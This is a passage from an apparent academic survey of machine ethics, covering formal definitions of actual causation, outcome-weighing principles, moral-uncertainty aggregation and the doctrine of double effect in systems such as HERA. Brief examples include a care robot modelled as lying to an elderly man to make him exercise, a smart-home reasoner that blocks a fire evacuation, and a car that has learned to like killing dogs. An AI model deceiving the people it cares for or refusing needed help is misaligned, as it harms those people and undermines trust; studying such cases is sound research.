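In his example, the first assassin does not shoot this time, and the second assassin kills the victim. The second bullet hits only if the second assassin fires and the first bullet does not hit. The first bullet's not hitting is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set for the second bullet's hitting, and it results from the first assassin's not shooting. This gives a path of direct causes from A₁ through BH₁ and BH₂ to V, so by the plain NESS test, the first assassin caused the death by not shooting.

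Beckers avoids this with the counterfactual NESS test, or CNESS. X = x is a CNESS cause of Y = y if it is a NESS cause along some path and X could have had another value that would not have been a NESS cause of Y = y along that path or any part of it. If the first assassin had fired, the shot would have killed the victim along the shorter path A₁, BH₁, V, whose variables are all on the longer path, so not shooting fails the test. In the original late-preemption case, the fatal shot causes the death along the short path. Not shooting would have led to death only through BH₂, which is not on that path, so the shot passes the test.

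The repair requires running the model with a different action, so CNESS is no longer as purely factual as Wright's test. But the repair doesn't require holding a variable at a value that contradicts its equation.

A defender of plain NESS can reply that the problem comes from using the same kind of variable for an action and its absence. In the action language of Sarmiento and colleagues, not shooting is not an event, so a search for why the first bullet had not hit ends at the initial state and never reaches the assassin. But for the same reason, a bystander who lets a child drown counts as causing nothing. In the model of Berreby and colleagues, where omissions are events, the absurd result returns if the programmer makes the absence of a first shot a precondition for the second bullet's hitting.

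### The prisoner and the loaded gun

Beckers's main argument against the Halpern-Pearl definition uses Halpern and Pearl's own Loader example. A prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B never fires it, and C shoots the prisoner. Halpern and Pearl say that A's loading did not cause the death because B never fired, and their definition gives the same result.

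Beckers then changes one detail, so that C shoots only if B doesn't. The equations are:

    D := (A ∧ B) ∨ C
    C := ¬B

Everyone does what they did before, and A's loading still plays no part in the death. But if A had not loaded and B had pulled the trigger, B's gun would have been empty, C would have held fire, and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved the prisoner. "A loaded and B did not shoot" is therefore a minimal cause under AC1 to AC3, and A's loading is part of it. By the NESS and CNESS tests, A's loading is not a cause, because it could only contribute to a sufficient set together with B's shooting, which did not happen.

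Defenders of Halpern and Pearl can reply that the loading is only part of a cause, and that parts of causes are not causes. This answers the example, but each shot by the two assassins who fire together is also only part of a cause. Unless the definition adds another way to distinguish the loader from the assassins, the reply excuses them all. The defenders could also accept the verdict. Once A had loaded the gun, B's pulling the trigger would no longer have saved the prisoner, so the loading did remove one way for the prisoner to survive.

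Beckers gives a second counterexample, from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders the members to join in a murder, and they all shoot at once. If D stands for the leader's decision, X for a member's shot and Y for the death, the equations are Y := X ∨ D and X := D. Changing D alone prevents the death, so by AC3 the leader's decision is the only cause, and the member's shot is not part of any cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". If the model instead has separate variables for the leader's order and the leader's own shot, the leader's and member's shots together form a minimal cause, as with the two assassins.

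| Is it a cause of the death? | But-for | Halpern-Pearl | NESS | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of two simultaneous shots | no | part of a cause | yes | yes |
| the faster assassin's shot | no | yes | yes | yes |
| the first assassin's not shooting | no | no | yes | no |
| A's loading, if C shoots only when B doesn't | no | part of a cause | no | no |
| the gang member's shot, with two variables | no | no | yes | yes |

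In all five rows, CNESS gives the answer most people would expect. This is good evidence for it, although Beckers chose the examples to argue for CNESS.

### Working backwards through a history

Other researchers define causation by working backwards through a history of actions. In *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, Batusov and Soutchanski (2018) do this using the situation calculus. They call an action the achievement cause of a condition if it changed the condition from false to true and no later action made it false again. They then compute what had to be true just before that action for it to be possible and to have this effect, and look for the achievement cause of that. Repeating this until nothing is left to explain gives a chain of causes.

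In one example, an engineer sets a railway switch so that a train takes the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. The procedure traces back from the arrival through both junctions to the condition that the switch is set one way or the other. That condition is always true and needs no cause, so the search ends without identifying the engineer's action as a cause of the arrival. The original Halpern-Pearl definition counts the action as a cause, but the modified version does not.

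The method handles preemption without any hypothetical changes, because the history shows which action came first. But it needs a strict order, so when the two assassins shoot simultaneously, we have to list one shot before the other, and only the shot we list first is a cause. Batusov and Soutchanski prove that when a causal model is translated into their logic, a variable's value is a Halpern-Pearl cause by itself exactly when it appears in the chain for every possible order, and part of a cause exactly when it appears for at least one.

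The 2019 slides *Logical Foundations for Actual Causality* add maintenance causes, which protect an outcome that already holds. A threat is an action that could have made the outcome false but did not. The maintenance cause is whatever brought about the condition that made the threat harmless.

Sarmiento and colleagues test this account on an electric circuit inspired by Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A person is strapped to electrodes, and current flows if the voltage source is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. At the start, only switch 1 is closed and the source is off. At time 0, someone opens switch 1 while someone else closes switch 2. At time 1, switch 3 closes and the source comes on, and at time 2 the person receives a shock.

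According to Sarmiento and colleagues, the older account would count switch 1's initial closed state and turning on the source as achievement causes, and closing switch 2 as a maintenance cause. They leave switch 3 out of the comparison because it closes at the same moment the source comes on. They find it unacceptable to include switch 1, which was open by the time any current flowed. Under their own definition, the causes are closing switches 2 and 3 and turning on the source.

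The disputed result depends on how one orders the two events at time 0. If switch 2 closes just before switch 1 opens, at least one switch is always closed. Batusov and Soutchanski's procedure then traces this condition to the initial situation, and treats the opening of switch 1 as a threat that the closing of switch 2 made harmless. If switch 1 opens first, there is a moment when all the switches are open. The closing of switch 2 is then an ordinary achievement cause, and the procedure no longer traces the condition to the initial situation. The example is therefore mainly evidence that such a theory needs simultaneous events, a need Batusov and Soutchanski had already noted.

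The disagreement over switch 3 is more substantial. In a strict sequence, it is never a cause, because switch 2 was already closed. Sarmiento and colleagues considered leaving it out for the same reason, but kept it because both switches were closed when the source came on and either would have carried the current. They concluded that closing first affects responsibility, which belongs to Wright's third stage.

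### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still mostly uses the situation calculus. In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) aim for a definition closer to the but-for test. They look for the shortest opening stretch of a history such that the outcome holds from the end of the stretch onwards, and would not occur if we deleted the stretch and any later actions that the deletion makes impossible.

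Liu and Belle acknowledge that their definition handles preemption badly. If a robot picks up object C and then object D, the definition counts both actions as the cause of its holding at least one of them, although the first was enough. In another example, the robot breaks C by dropping it, then picks up D, cools it until it is brittle and drops it too. The definition gives the cause of something being broken as picking up C, dropping it and picking up D. Picking up D is included only because deleting it makes the rest of the second breakage impossible. An ethical agent using this definition would blame whoever picked up D for damage already done. Liu and Belle prove that their cause always contains the whole of Batusov and Soutchanski's chain, so it errs by including too much.

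Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, deal with gradual change, which the discrete event engines cannot represent. In their model of a nuclear power plant, the core warms by 35 degrees a second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have. The temperature can pass a danger threshold between two actions, so there may be no action at the moment the outcome becomes true. They give two definitions of the primary cause and prove them equivalent. One can be checked with a modified but-for test, in which the outcome no longer follows once the cause and the actions it preempted are removed from the history. The definitions cover only the primary cause, not the chain of causes leading to it.

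Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, extend this research to games in which several agents move at the same time. This removes the restriction to one action at a time, which caused the problem with the switches.

### Causing, enabling and preventing

All these definitions sort events into causes and non-causes. Berreby and colleagues distinguish four relations, depending on whether the outcome occurred or was avoided and whether it was an automatic event or someone's choice.

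| | Automatic event | Action or omission |
|---|---|---|
| It occurred | causes | enables |
| It was avoided | prevents | excludes |

They call the relations in the first column strong and those in the second weak, because a choice also depends on the person who makes it. If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John only tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat then harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John enables Pat's action. A person can also enable an omission. If someone hands an alcoholic a cocktail and the alcoholic doesn't drink it, handing it over enabled the choice not to drink.

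An event prevents an automatic event if it removes one of that event's preconditions, directly or through a chain of events, while all the others hold. Stopping a car therefore does not prevent a collision if nobody was on the road, even though no collision occurs. In the trolley problem, throwing the switch causes the crash that kills the one person and prevents the crash that would have killed the five.

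Causes form chains in this model, but Berreby and colleagues don't chain the weaker relations, because it isn't obvious what to call the relation between an event that enables an action and a further event that the action prevents. As a result, the model doesn't directly link John's information to Sam's injury, and a machine forbidden only to cause harm could give Sam's address to Pat. To rule this out, a programmer has to write a principle that mentions enabling.

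Once the program has found a link, it can put counterfactual questions to it by comparing simulations:

- Would the outcome have failed to occur if the agent had chosen differently and everyone else had acted the same as far as possible?
- Was the agent's choice the only way to bring the outcome about?
- Would the outcome have been unavoidable without that choice?
- Did the choice make the outcome unavoidable?

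The but-for test is again the first question here, but failing it no longer rules out causation. Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian crossing a motorway, and another car would certainly have hit the pedestrian otherwise. The first driver still caused the injury, although we would not usually hold them fully liable. The last question distinguishes between two cooks who each light an oven and leave, after which a fire starts. One knows that nobody else can get into the kitchen to turn the oven off, while the other expects the next baker to do it, but the baker doesn't turn up.

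## Principles that weigh outcomes

A causal trace lists what an action led to. To turn that list into a verdict, an outcome-based principle needs a weight for each consequence and a rule for comparing the weights. In Berreby and colleagues' 2017 framework, the weights come from the model of the good and the rule from the model of the right.

### Putting a weight on an event

A programmer can define the good through rights or through values. Under the rights-based definition, an event that involves people is bad if it violates a right and good if it does not. In simplified notation:

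    bad(E,X,M) ← involves(E,X), violates(E,M), right(M).
    good(E,X,M) ← involves(E,X), not violates(E,M), right(M).

Here E is the event, X the number of people involved and M the right. No event that involves people can be neutral towards a right. Because of the "not", an event that burns down someone's house is credited with respecting property if the programmer forgot to record the damage.

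Under the value-based definition, an event is good if it displays a value such as helpfulness and bad if it displays the opposite. An event that displays neither has no weight.

The program then multiplies three numbers: how many people the event affects, the weight of the group they belong to, and the weight of the right or value. A programmer might give children more weight than adults, or the right to life more weight than the right to property. The event's overall weight is

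    weight(E) = Σ_good (people × group × value) − Σ_bad (people × group × value)

Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 3, politeness a weight of 1, and each person a weight of 1. An event that helps five people but involves rudeness to two of them weighs 5 × 1 × 3 − 2 × 1 × 1 = 13. An action's total weight is the sum of the weights of its consequences.

Berreby and colleagues call the choice of weights "nontrivial" and present their method as one of many. Any such method puts very different harms on a single scale. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* gives the example of an injury worth −10 and a death worth −100. Ten injuries then count as much as one death, which does not match intuition.

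### Rules for reaching a verdict

The framework contains five principles that work from these weights. Leaving out simulations and time points, an action A is impermissible if:

    imp(pureBad,A) ← badCons(A), not goodCons(A).
    imp(leastBad,A) ← worst(A,N), worst(B,M), N < M.
    imp(benCosts,A) ← total(A,N), N < 0.
    imp(actUti,A) ← total(A,N), total(B,M), N < M.
    imp(ruleUti,A) ← instance(A,R), ruleTotal(R,N), N < 0.

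Any action that a principle does not reject is permissible under it.

The ban on purely harmful acts rejects an action that has at least one bad consequence and no good ones. The principle of the least bad consequence compares actions only by their worst consequences, and rejects an action if an alternative's worst consequence is less bad. It suits an agent that expects bad luck. The principle of benefits over costs rejects an action if the total value of its consequences is negative.

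Act utilitarianism rejects an action if any alternative would produce more total good. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes a program called JEREMY that applied this principle with pleasure as the measure of good. Critics objected that act utilitarianism conflicts with intuition, and JEREMY's developers responded with a second program that follows several duties instead.

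Rule utilitarianism assesses kinds of action. If "do not steal" is the rule with the best consequences, stealing is wrong even when a particular theft would feed a starving child. The program adds up the totals of all the actions that fall under a rule and rejects every one of them if the sum is negative. This only roughly approximates the philosophical idea, which concerns what would happen if people in general followed the rule, because the program counts only the few actions in the scenario.

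*Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) extended the framework and compared the principles more closely. The least-bad principle and both kinds of utilitarianism are relative, so adding an option can change the verdict on another. Benefits over costs and the ban on purely harmful acts apply to each action regardless of the alternatives. A principle that selects the best option always permits at least one action, but one that sets a fixed standard may permit none. Benefits over costs is also stricter than the ban on purely harmful acts. It rejects every action the ban rejects, since an action with only bad consequences has a negative total, and it rejects some others too.

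A code of conduct works differently. Berreby and colleagues model the prohibition on killing, which appears in the Ten Commandments and, in other words, in the medical profession's Declaration of Geneva:

    imp(conduct,A) ← causes(A,kill).

The rule needs a causal trace but no weights, and it treats one death and a hundred alike. The extended version tests it on a trolley problem with two people on the side track. The agent can throw the switch or push the onlooker. Either action saves five people, but the push kills one and the switch kills two, so the push scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the switch 5 − 2 = 3. Act utilitarianism permits only the push. The code rejects both actions. The test did not include doing nothing as an option.

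### Three treatments, two definitions of the good

The example of the doctor with three experimental treatments shows how the principles interact. Per 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. If the good is helpfulness, each treatment's total is its cures minus its deaths, which gives −5, 5 and 20. If the good is the right to life, the total is all survivors, cured or not, minus deaths, which gives 60, 50 and 40.

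| Principle | Permits, if the good is helpfulness | Permits, if the good is the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | all three | all three |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits over costs | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all three | all three |
| Code of conduct | none | none |

Every treatment cures someone, so none is purely harmful. The worst consequence of each is its group of deaths, which is smallest for Alpha under either definition. Under one definition, Alpha's total is −5, so benefits over costs rejects it, and act utilitarianism favours Gamma, the treatment with the most deaths. Under the other, Alpha's total is 60, so benefits over costs accepts it, and act utilitarianism favours Alpha, the treatment with the fewest deaths. Rule utilitarianism

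 gives all three the same result because the program classes them as instances of giving "uncertain cures". The sum for this rule is 20 or 150, depending on the definition, so Alpha passes even when it does more harm than good. The doctrine of double effect rejects Gamma because thirty of its cures depend on organs from the patients it kills, but this dependence doesn't affect the totals.

The right-to-life total always equals 100 minus twice the number of deaths, because the program now counts cured and unchanged patients the same. A treatment that killed one patient and cured nobody would score 98 and beat all three, which is odd when the doctor's purpose is to cure people.

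In the extended version, an event no longer counts as good just because it doesn't violate a right. It has to restore the condition that the right protects or prevent something bad. If we apply this definition to the right to life and count only what the treatments cause, the totals become −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism still selects Alpha, but all three treatments now fail the principle of benefits over costs and even the ban on purely harmful acts. The programmer's definition of the good therefore determines whether a utilitarian doctor gives Gamma or Alpha, and whether any treatment passes a cost-benefit test.

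Adding a value can have the same effect. Berreby and colleagues add respect for the dead, with the same weight as helpfulness. Gamma's transplants violate this value for 30 donors, so Gamma's total falls from 20 to −10 and act utilitarianism selects Beta. The extended version also puts Beta and Gamma under one rule and Alpha under another. The totals under Beta's rule now sum to 5 − 10 = −5, so rule utilitarianism rejects Beta because of Gamma's negative total.

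Which treatments are permitted also depends on how the programmer divides up events. The 2017 program treats all of a treatment's deaths as one event. The extended version splits the patients into 20 groups of five, which makes the death of one group the worst consequence of every treatment. The least-bad principle then permits all three treatments. If the program adds up the deaths before comparing them, again only Alpha passes.

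Applying the principles takes little computing time. On a desktop computer, the extended version took 1.8 seconds to process the medical dilemma, including 1.6 seconds to predict events and 0.16 seconds to apply all the principles.

### Comparing outcomes without adding them up

HERA's Pareto principle avoids putting all harms on one scale. It needs to know which consequences are good and which are bad, but not by how much. Lindner and colleagues say that one option dominates another if:

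- it has all the good consequences of the other option;
- it has no bad consequences that the other option lacks;
- it has an extra good consequence, or avoids one of the other option's bad ones.

An option is permissible if no available alternative dominates it.

In the trolley problem, throwing the switch has one good consequence, the survival of the five, and one bad consequence, the death of the one. The good consequence of refraining is the survival of the one, and the bad consequence is the death of the five. Each option lacks the other's good consequence, so neither dominates the other and the principle permits both. It would still permit both with a million people on the main track, because applying it does not involve comparing the sizes of the two harms.

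The Pareto principle gives a definite answer when an action leaves nobody worse off. In Lindner and colleagues' boat dilemma, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest person into the sea. That person dies either way, while the other three survive only if the crew acts. Throwing the person overboard dominates refraining, so the principle permits only that action. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult, so a robot could treat disagreement between the two as a sign that it faces a hard case.

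In the extended version of the three-treatment example, each treatment kills patients whom the other two spare, so no treatment dominates another and the Pareto principle permits all three.

### When principles disagree

An agent that holds several principles can look for an option that passes them all. Throwing the switch passes both the utilitarian and the Pareto principle. With helpfulness as the good, though, no treatment passes all five outcome-based principles, because the least-bad principle permits only Alpha and act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. When no option passes every principle, a robot that uses HERA can ask a human. HERA's designers also suggest giving robots different personalities by giving them different principles.

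A firefighting robot may have no time to ask for guidance, so its designers could choose a moral theory for it in advance. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports two objections to relying on a single theory, both from a 2017 paper by Bogosian. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate on such a machine, and any single choice is probably wrong because there are so many rival theories.

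The best-known alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory scores every action for choiceworthiness, and the agent has a credence in each theory, which is its confidence expressed as a number between 0 and 1. For each action, the agent multiplies each theory's score by its credence in that theory and adds the results, then picks the action with the highest total. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong. A robot can enter only one of two burning rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person. The left-hand room has four registered residents, with a 50 per cent chance that they are at home.

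| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it has 99 per cent confidence in a theory that favours going left. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory that almost nobody accepts determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes to it. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a method can be by their definition. They propose a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme scores, or the median, which they prove is not fanatical at all. With the median, the robot goes left. But when there are only two theories, the median always follows the one with more credence, so a theory with 51 per cent would determine the choice however high the stakes were according to the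 other.

The large numbers might also result from the choice of units. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that a theory gains influence if we express its scores in smaller units, and that utilitarianism and deontology may have no common unit. They want a theory's influence to depend only on its credence. In one of their methods, each theory receives the same voting budget for a series of decisions. They trained learning agents on simple trolley problems and found two flaws in this method. A theory gains no extra influence when more is at stake for it, and the agent can never choose a compromise that is no theory's first choice.

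Their other method, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same spread. In the burning rooms case, the single-decision version gives the left room +1 and the right room −1 under utilitarianism, and the reverse under deontology. The left room wins by 0.98 to −0.98. Szabo and colleagues would object that the difference in scale cannot be "normalised away", because it reflects the force of an obligation. Calculation cannot settle this dispute, which is over whether −10,000 expresses a real moral claim or just a choice of units.

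In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that credences should also depend on the situation. In their example, the robot must choose between an unconscious patient and a store of insulin in a country under blockade. It has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of its utilitarian judgement about the insulin, but not of its utilitarian judgement about the patient.

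If the weights given to theories differ between actions, an agent can choose an action that every theory scores lower than the alternative. Suppose one theory scores action a at 10 and action b at 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1. With equal credences, a wins by 6 to 5. If the situation reduces the credence in the first theory to 0.1 for action a only, a scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and b still scores 5, so the agent chooses b. Szabo and Modgil accept such results as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. A critic could reply that doubts about a forecast belong in the scores. If the robot lowered its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save and left the credences unchanged, it would never choose an action that all the theories score lower.

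*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) has the agent imagine looking back on its choice from each possible outcome, instead of combining scores. An outcome counts against an action if it violates a theory that some outcome of an alternative respects, and the action was more likely than the alternative to violate that theory. The agent picks the action least likely to lead to such an outcome. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. Every outcome of making the beauty product counts against that choice, because the company gave up the chance to save lives. Failed research doesn't count against choosing the research, because the company accepted the risk when it made the decision. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the method to sequences of actions and lets designers rank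 the theories or leave them tied.

### When the values themselves are uncertain

These methods handle uncertainty about which theory is right. HERA also handles uncertainty about what is good. Its agent holds several causal models with different utilities, assigns each a probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes people.

Lindner and colleagues demonstrate this on a problem that Stuart Armstrong devised, in which a robot must either bake a cake or kill three people and does not know which is good. A cake is worth +1 or −1 and the three deaths +3 or −3, which gives four models. The robot assumes that people praise something with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is not, and that they condemn bad things in the same way. It sees someone praise a cake and then someone condemn a death. For a given principle, the robot's degree of belief that an action is permissible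 is the total probability of the models in which the principle permits it.

| | At the start | After the praise | After the condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Only cakes are good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Only deaths are good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Both are good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Baking is permissible (utilitarian) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Killing is permissible (utilitarian) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
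| Baking is permissible (Pareto) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Killing is permissible (Pareto) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Praise for the cake does not change the utilitarian beliefs. The utility of the deaths is larger in magnitude, so the better option depends only on whether deaths are good or bad. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether human utilitarians also find such praise uninformative.

The robot's belief that killing is permissible under the Pareto principle remains at 0.36 because the size of a harm makes no difference under that principle. If cakes and deaths are both bad, each option does a harm that the other avoids, so both are permissible. A robot that accepted any action with a belief above one third would still consider the killing acceptable, and Lindner and colleagues do not specify how high the belief must be before the robot may act.

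## Principles about means and intentions

Outcome-based principles ignore how an action leads to its results, so they cannot distinguish throwing the switch from pushing the onlooker. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes them by letting an agent accept harm as a proportionate side effect, but not intend harm or use it as a means. The doctrine comes from Catholic theology, and Thomas Aquinas gave an early version. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) cites an experiment with trolley problems in which people's choices fitted the doctrine whatever their background or ethical views. To apply the doctrine, a machine needs information about what the agent intends and which consequences cause others.

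### Double effect in HERA

HERA represents a situation with a causal agency model, M = (A, C, F, I, u, W). A contains the actions and C the consequences, and each is a variable that is either true or false. F contains an equation for each consequence, and the equations cannot form loops. I lists what the agent intends by each action. The agent always intends the action itself, cannot intend something and its opposite, and can intend only consequences that the action influences. u assigns whole-number utilities to actions and consequences, and W contains the options, each of which makes exactly one action true.

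HERA uses the but-for test to find an action's direct consequences. Under double effect, an action is permissible if:

- the action itself is not bad;
- no intended consequence is bad;
- at least one intended consequence is good;
- no bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one;
- the utilities of the direct consequences add up to more than zero.

HERA builds on a formal semantics that Bentzen, one of its developers, proposed in 2016 for ethical dilemmas of social robots.

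In the trolley case, the bystander intends the five to survive, and their survival does not depend on the death on the side track. The death is therefore not a means, and since the total utility is above zero, HERA permits throwing the switch.

Lindner and colleagues also model a care robot that looks after Mr Smith, an elderly man who will not exercise. The robot tells him, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The equations form a chain:

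    c₁ := a₁    (the lie gives Mr Smith a false belief)
    c₂ := c₁    (the belief motivates him)
    c₃ := c₂    (he exercises)
    c₄ := c₃    (he is healthy)

The false belief is worth −1 and his health +5, so the utilitarian principle requires the lie. Double effect forbids it, because without the false belief he would not become healthy. If the programmer instead assigns the −1 to the act of lying, the lie already fails the condition that the action itself is not bad.

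The paper is inconsistent about doing nothing in the trolley case. In the text, double effect permits refraining, but the summary of verdicts lists the principle as not applicable. Read literally, the conditions would forbid refraining, since refraining has no direct consequences in these models and the agent can't intend a good one. The robot would then be forbidden both to lie and to refrain from lying, so "not applicable" is the more sensible reading.

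Double effect requires a good intention, so if cakes and deaths are both bad, it forbids both options for the robot that must choose between baking and killing, unlike the Pareto principle. The robot's final belief that killing is permissible is therefore 0.20 instead of 0.36.

### The man in the lifeboat

In the boat dilemma, let a₁ stand for throwing the heaviest man overboard. The equations are:

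    c₁ := ¬a₁         (the boat sinks)
    c₂ := a₁ ∨ c₁     (the man dies)
    c₃ := c₁          (the other three die)

The man's death is worth −1, the deaths of the others −3, and their survival +3. The crew intends that the others survive. HERA permits the throw, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to conflict with the ban on bad means. They explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death. If we force a₁ to be false, the boat sinks and he dies anyway.

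We can derive the verdict from the equations without this explanation. The ban on bad means applies only if the man's death brings about the rescue of the others. If the crew throws him overboard but we force c₂ to be false, as if he could swim to shore, the boat still floats and the others still live. They are saved because he is out of the boat, and his death contributes nothing.

The but-for test keeps his death out of the total, which is 3. Under the NESS test that Sarmiento and colleagues use, the throw would count as a cause of the death, since it was enough to kill him and the boat never sank. The total would then be −1 + 3 = 2, which is still above zero, so HERA's conditions permit the throw under either test. The choice of test would change the verdict only if the throw saved a single person, because the total would then be 1 under the but-for test and 0 under NESS. The choice matters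 more for a rule such as "never cause a death", which the crew would break under NESS but not under the but-for test.

The programmer's choice of variables has a larger effect. A programmer who saw no point in distinguishing being thrown overboard from drowning could use one variable, e, for both, with e := a₁ and c₁ := ¬e. If e has a utility of −1, something bad now keeps the boat afloat, and HERA would forbid the throw.

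### The house that would not evacuate

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) report a case in which the ban on bad means had an unwanted result. They used Juno, a reimplementation of HERA, to model a smart home with a fire at night. The house can turn on the lights and tell people to leave, but people can leave only if they can see. The programmers gave the lights a utility of −1 because they use electricity, and gave people's safety a utility of +10.

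The reasoner ruled out evacuating the house because the lights being on was bad and was a cause of people being able to see, leave and reach safety. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, the lights also break the ban on intending anything bad, because the model lists them as an intended consequence. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that having the people affected approve a list of values isn't enough, since many of them would have missed this problem too.

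The developers of Juno could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The cost then becomes a side effect, and double effect permits the evacuation. But the same change would also permit the care robot's lie if the harm of a lie is the loss of trust that results from the false belief, because that harm is then a side effect too. The formal principle gives the programmer no way to determine which of these changes is legitimate.

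A designer can also state the doctrine in ordinary language. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", with an article that distinguishes intending harm as a means or an end from foreseeing it as a side effect. An agent applying this distinction would still have to decide whether the electricity or the false belief counts as a harmful means.

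### Treating means as intentions

Berreby and colleagues give their program no list of intentions for double effect. In simplified notation, their rules are:

    imp(dde,A) ← bad(A).
    imp(dde,A) ← causes(A,E1), causes(E1,E2), bad(E1), good(E2).
    imp(dde,A) ← imp(benCosts,A).

Principles about means and intentions reject an action if it is bad in itself, if one of its bad consequences leads to a good one, or if it does more harm than good. For Berreby and colleagues, using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it, so the second rule has to cover both.

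If the good is helpfulness, only Beta passes among the doctor's three treatments. Alpha does more harm than good, and Gamma's transplants make deaths a means to cures. Beta does more good than harm, and none of its deaths contributes to a cure. If the good is the right to life, Alpha also does more good than harm, so it passes too.

Equating means with intentions misses harm that an agent wants for its own sake. If a bystander throws the switch because he hates the person on the side track, these rules permit it, since the death is not a means of saving anyone. HERA would forbid it if someone had listed the death among the bystander's intentions. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their framework handles intention only implicitly.

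### Proving what an agent intends

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive the intention instead of entering it directly. Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation to the event calculus. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends at time t that φ be true. The logic is quantified, so its formulas can describe all agents or some moment.

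Treating knowledge as an ordinary relation in first-order logic can produce contradictions. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. First-order logic allows us to replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", which implies that the agent does know that Moe is the killer. The special operators block this replacement.

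Under their version of double effect, an action must not be forbidden, and its net utility up to a chosen time must exceed a threshold γ. The agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one. To test whether one effect is a means to another, they remove every statement about the people and objects involved in the first effect and check whether the second still follows. If a stone breaks a window, removing the stone leaves the window intact, so the throw was a means. They admit that the test is imperfect, because when a bat hits a window, the test removes the window along with the bat.

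The test case is a trolley heading for two people. A switch can divert it towards a third person, or someone can push that person in front of it. Each death counts as −1 and γ is 0.5. The program is given the obligation to save the two, along with the facts that the agent knows the situation and believes it has this obligation, and derives that the agent intends to save them. An automated theorem prover, ShadowProver, then checked the conditions on intentions and means. Using the switch met all of them, and the push violated only the ban on harmful means. None of the reported simulations or checks took much more than a second.

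The programmer still has to supply the obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also omit from the formalisation a clause they consider important, because the "what if" reasoning it requires is hard to automate. The clause is that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to do harm. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketches an algorithm to help automate proofs in the logic. By then, researchers had also used the logic to model weakness of will and virtue ethics.

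Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to check systems that do not use their logic. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a human. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with double effect, even though both have the same utilities and did the same thing. A verifier therefore needs access to a system's intentions, and asking the system to report them would mean relying on its honesty.

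### Deriving intentions from preferences

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that utilities alone do not determine intentions. Most people would love to win a million dollars but do not intend to, because they know they cannot make it happen. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) combine utilities with beliefs. Their agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would not have chosen the action had the action made no difference to that outcome.

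In the formal version, an agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing action a if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

- EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′ with O′ fixed as under a), where a′ ranges over a reference set of alternative actions;
- no smaller part of O′ meets the condition above.

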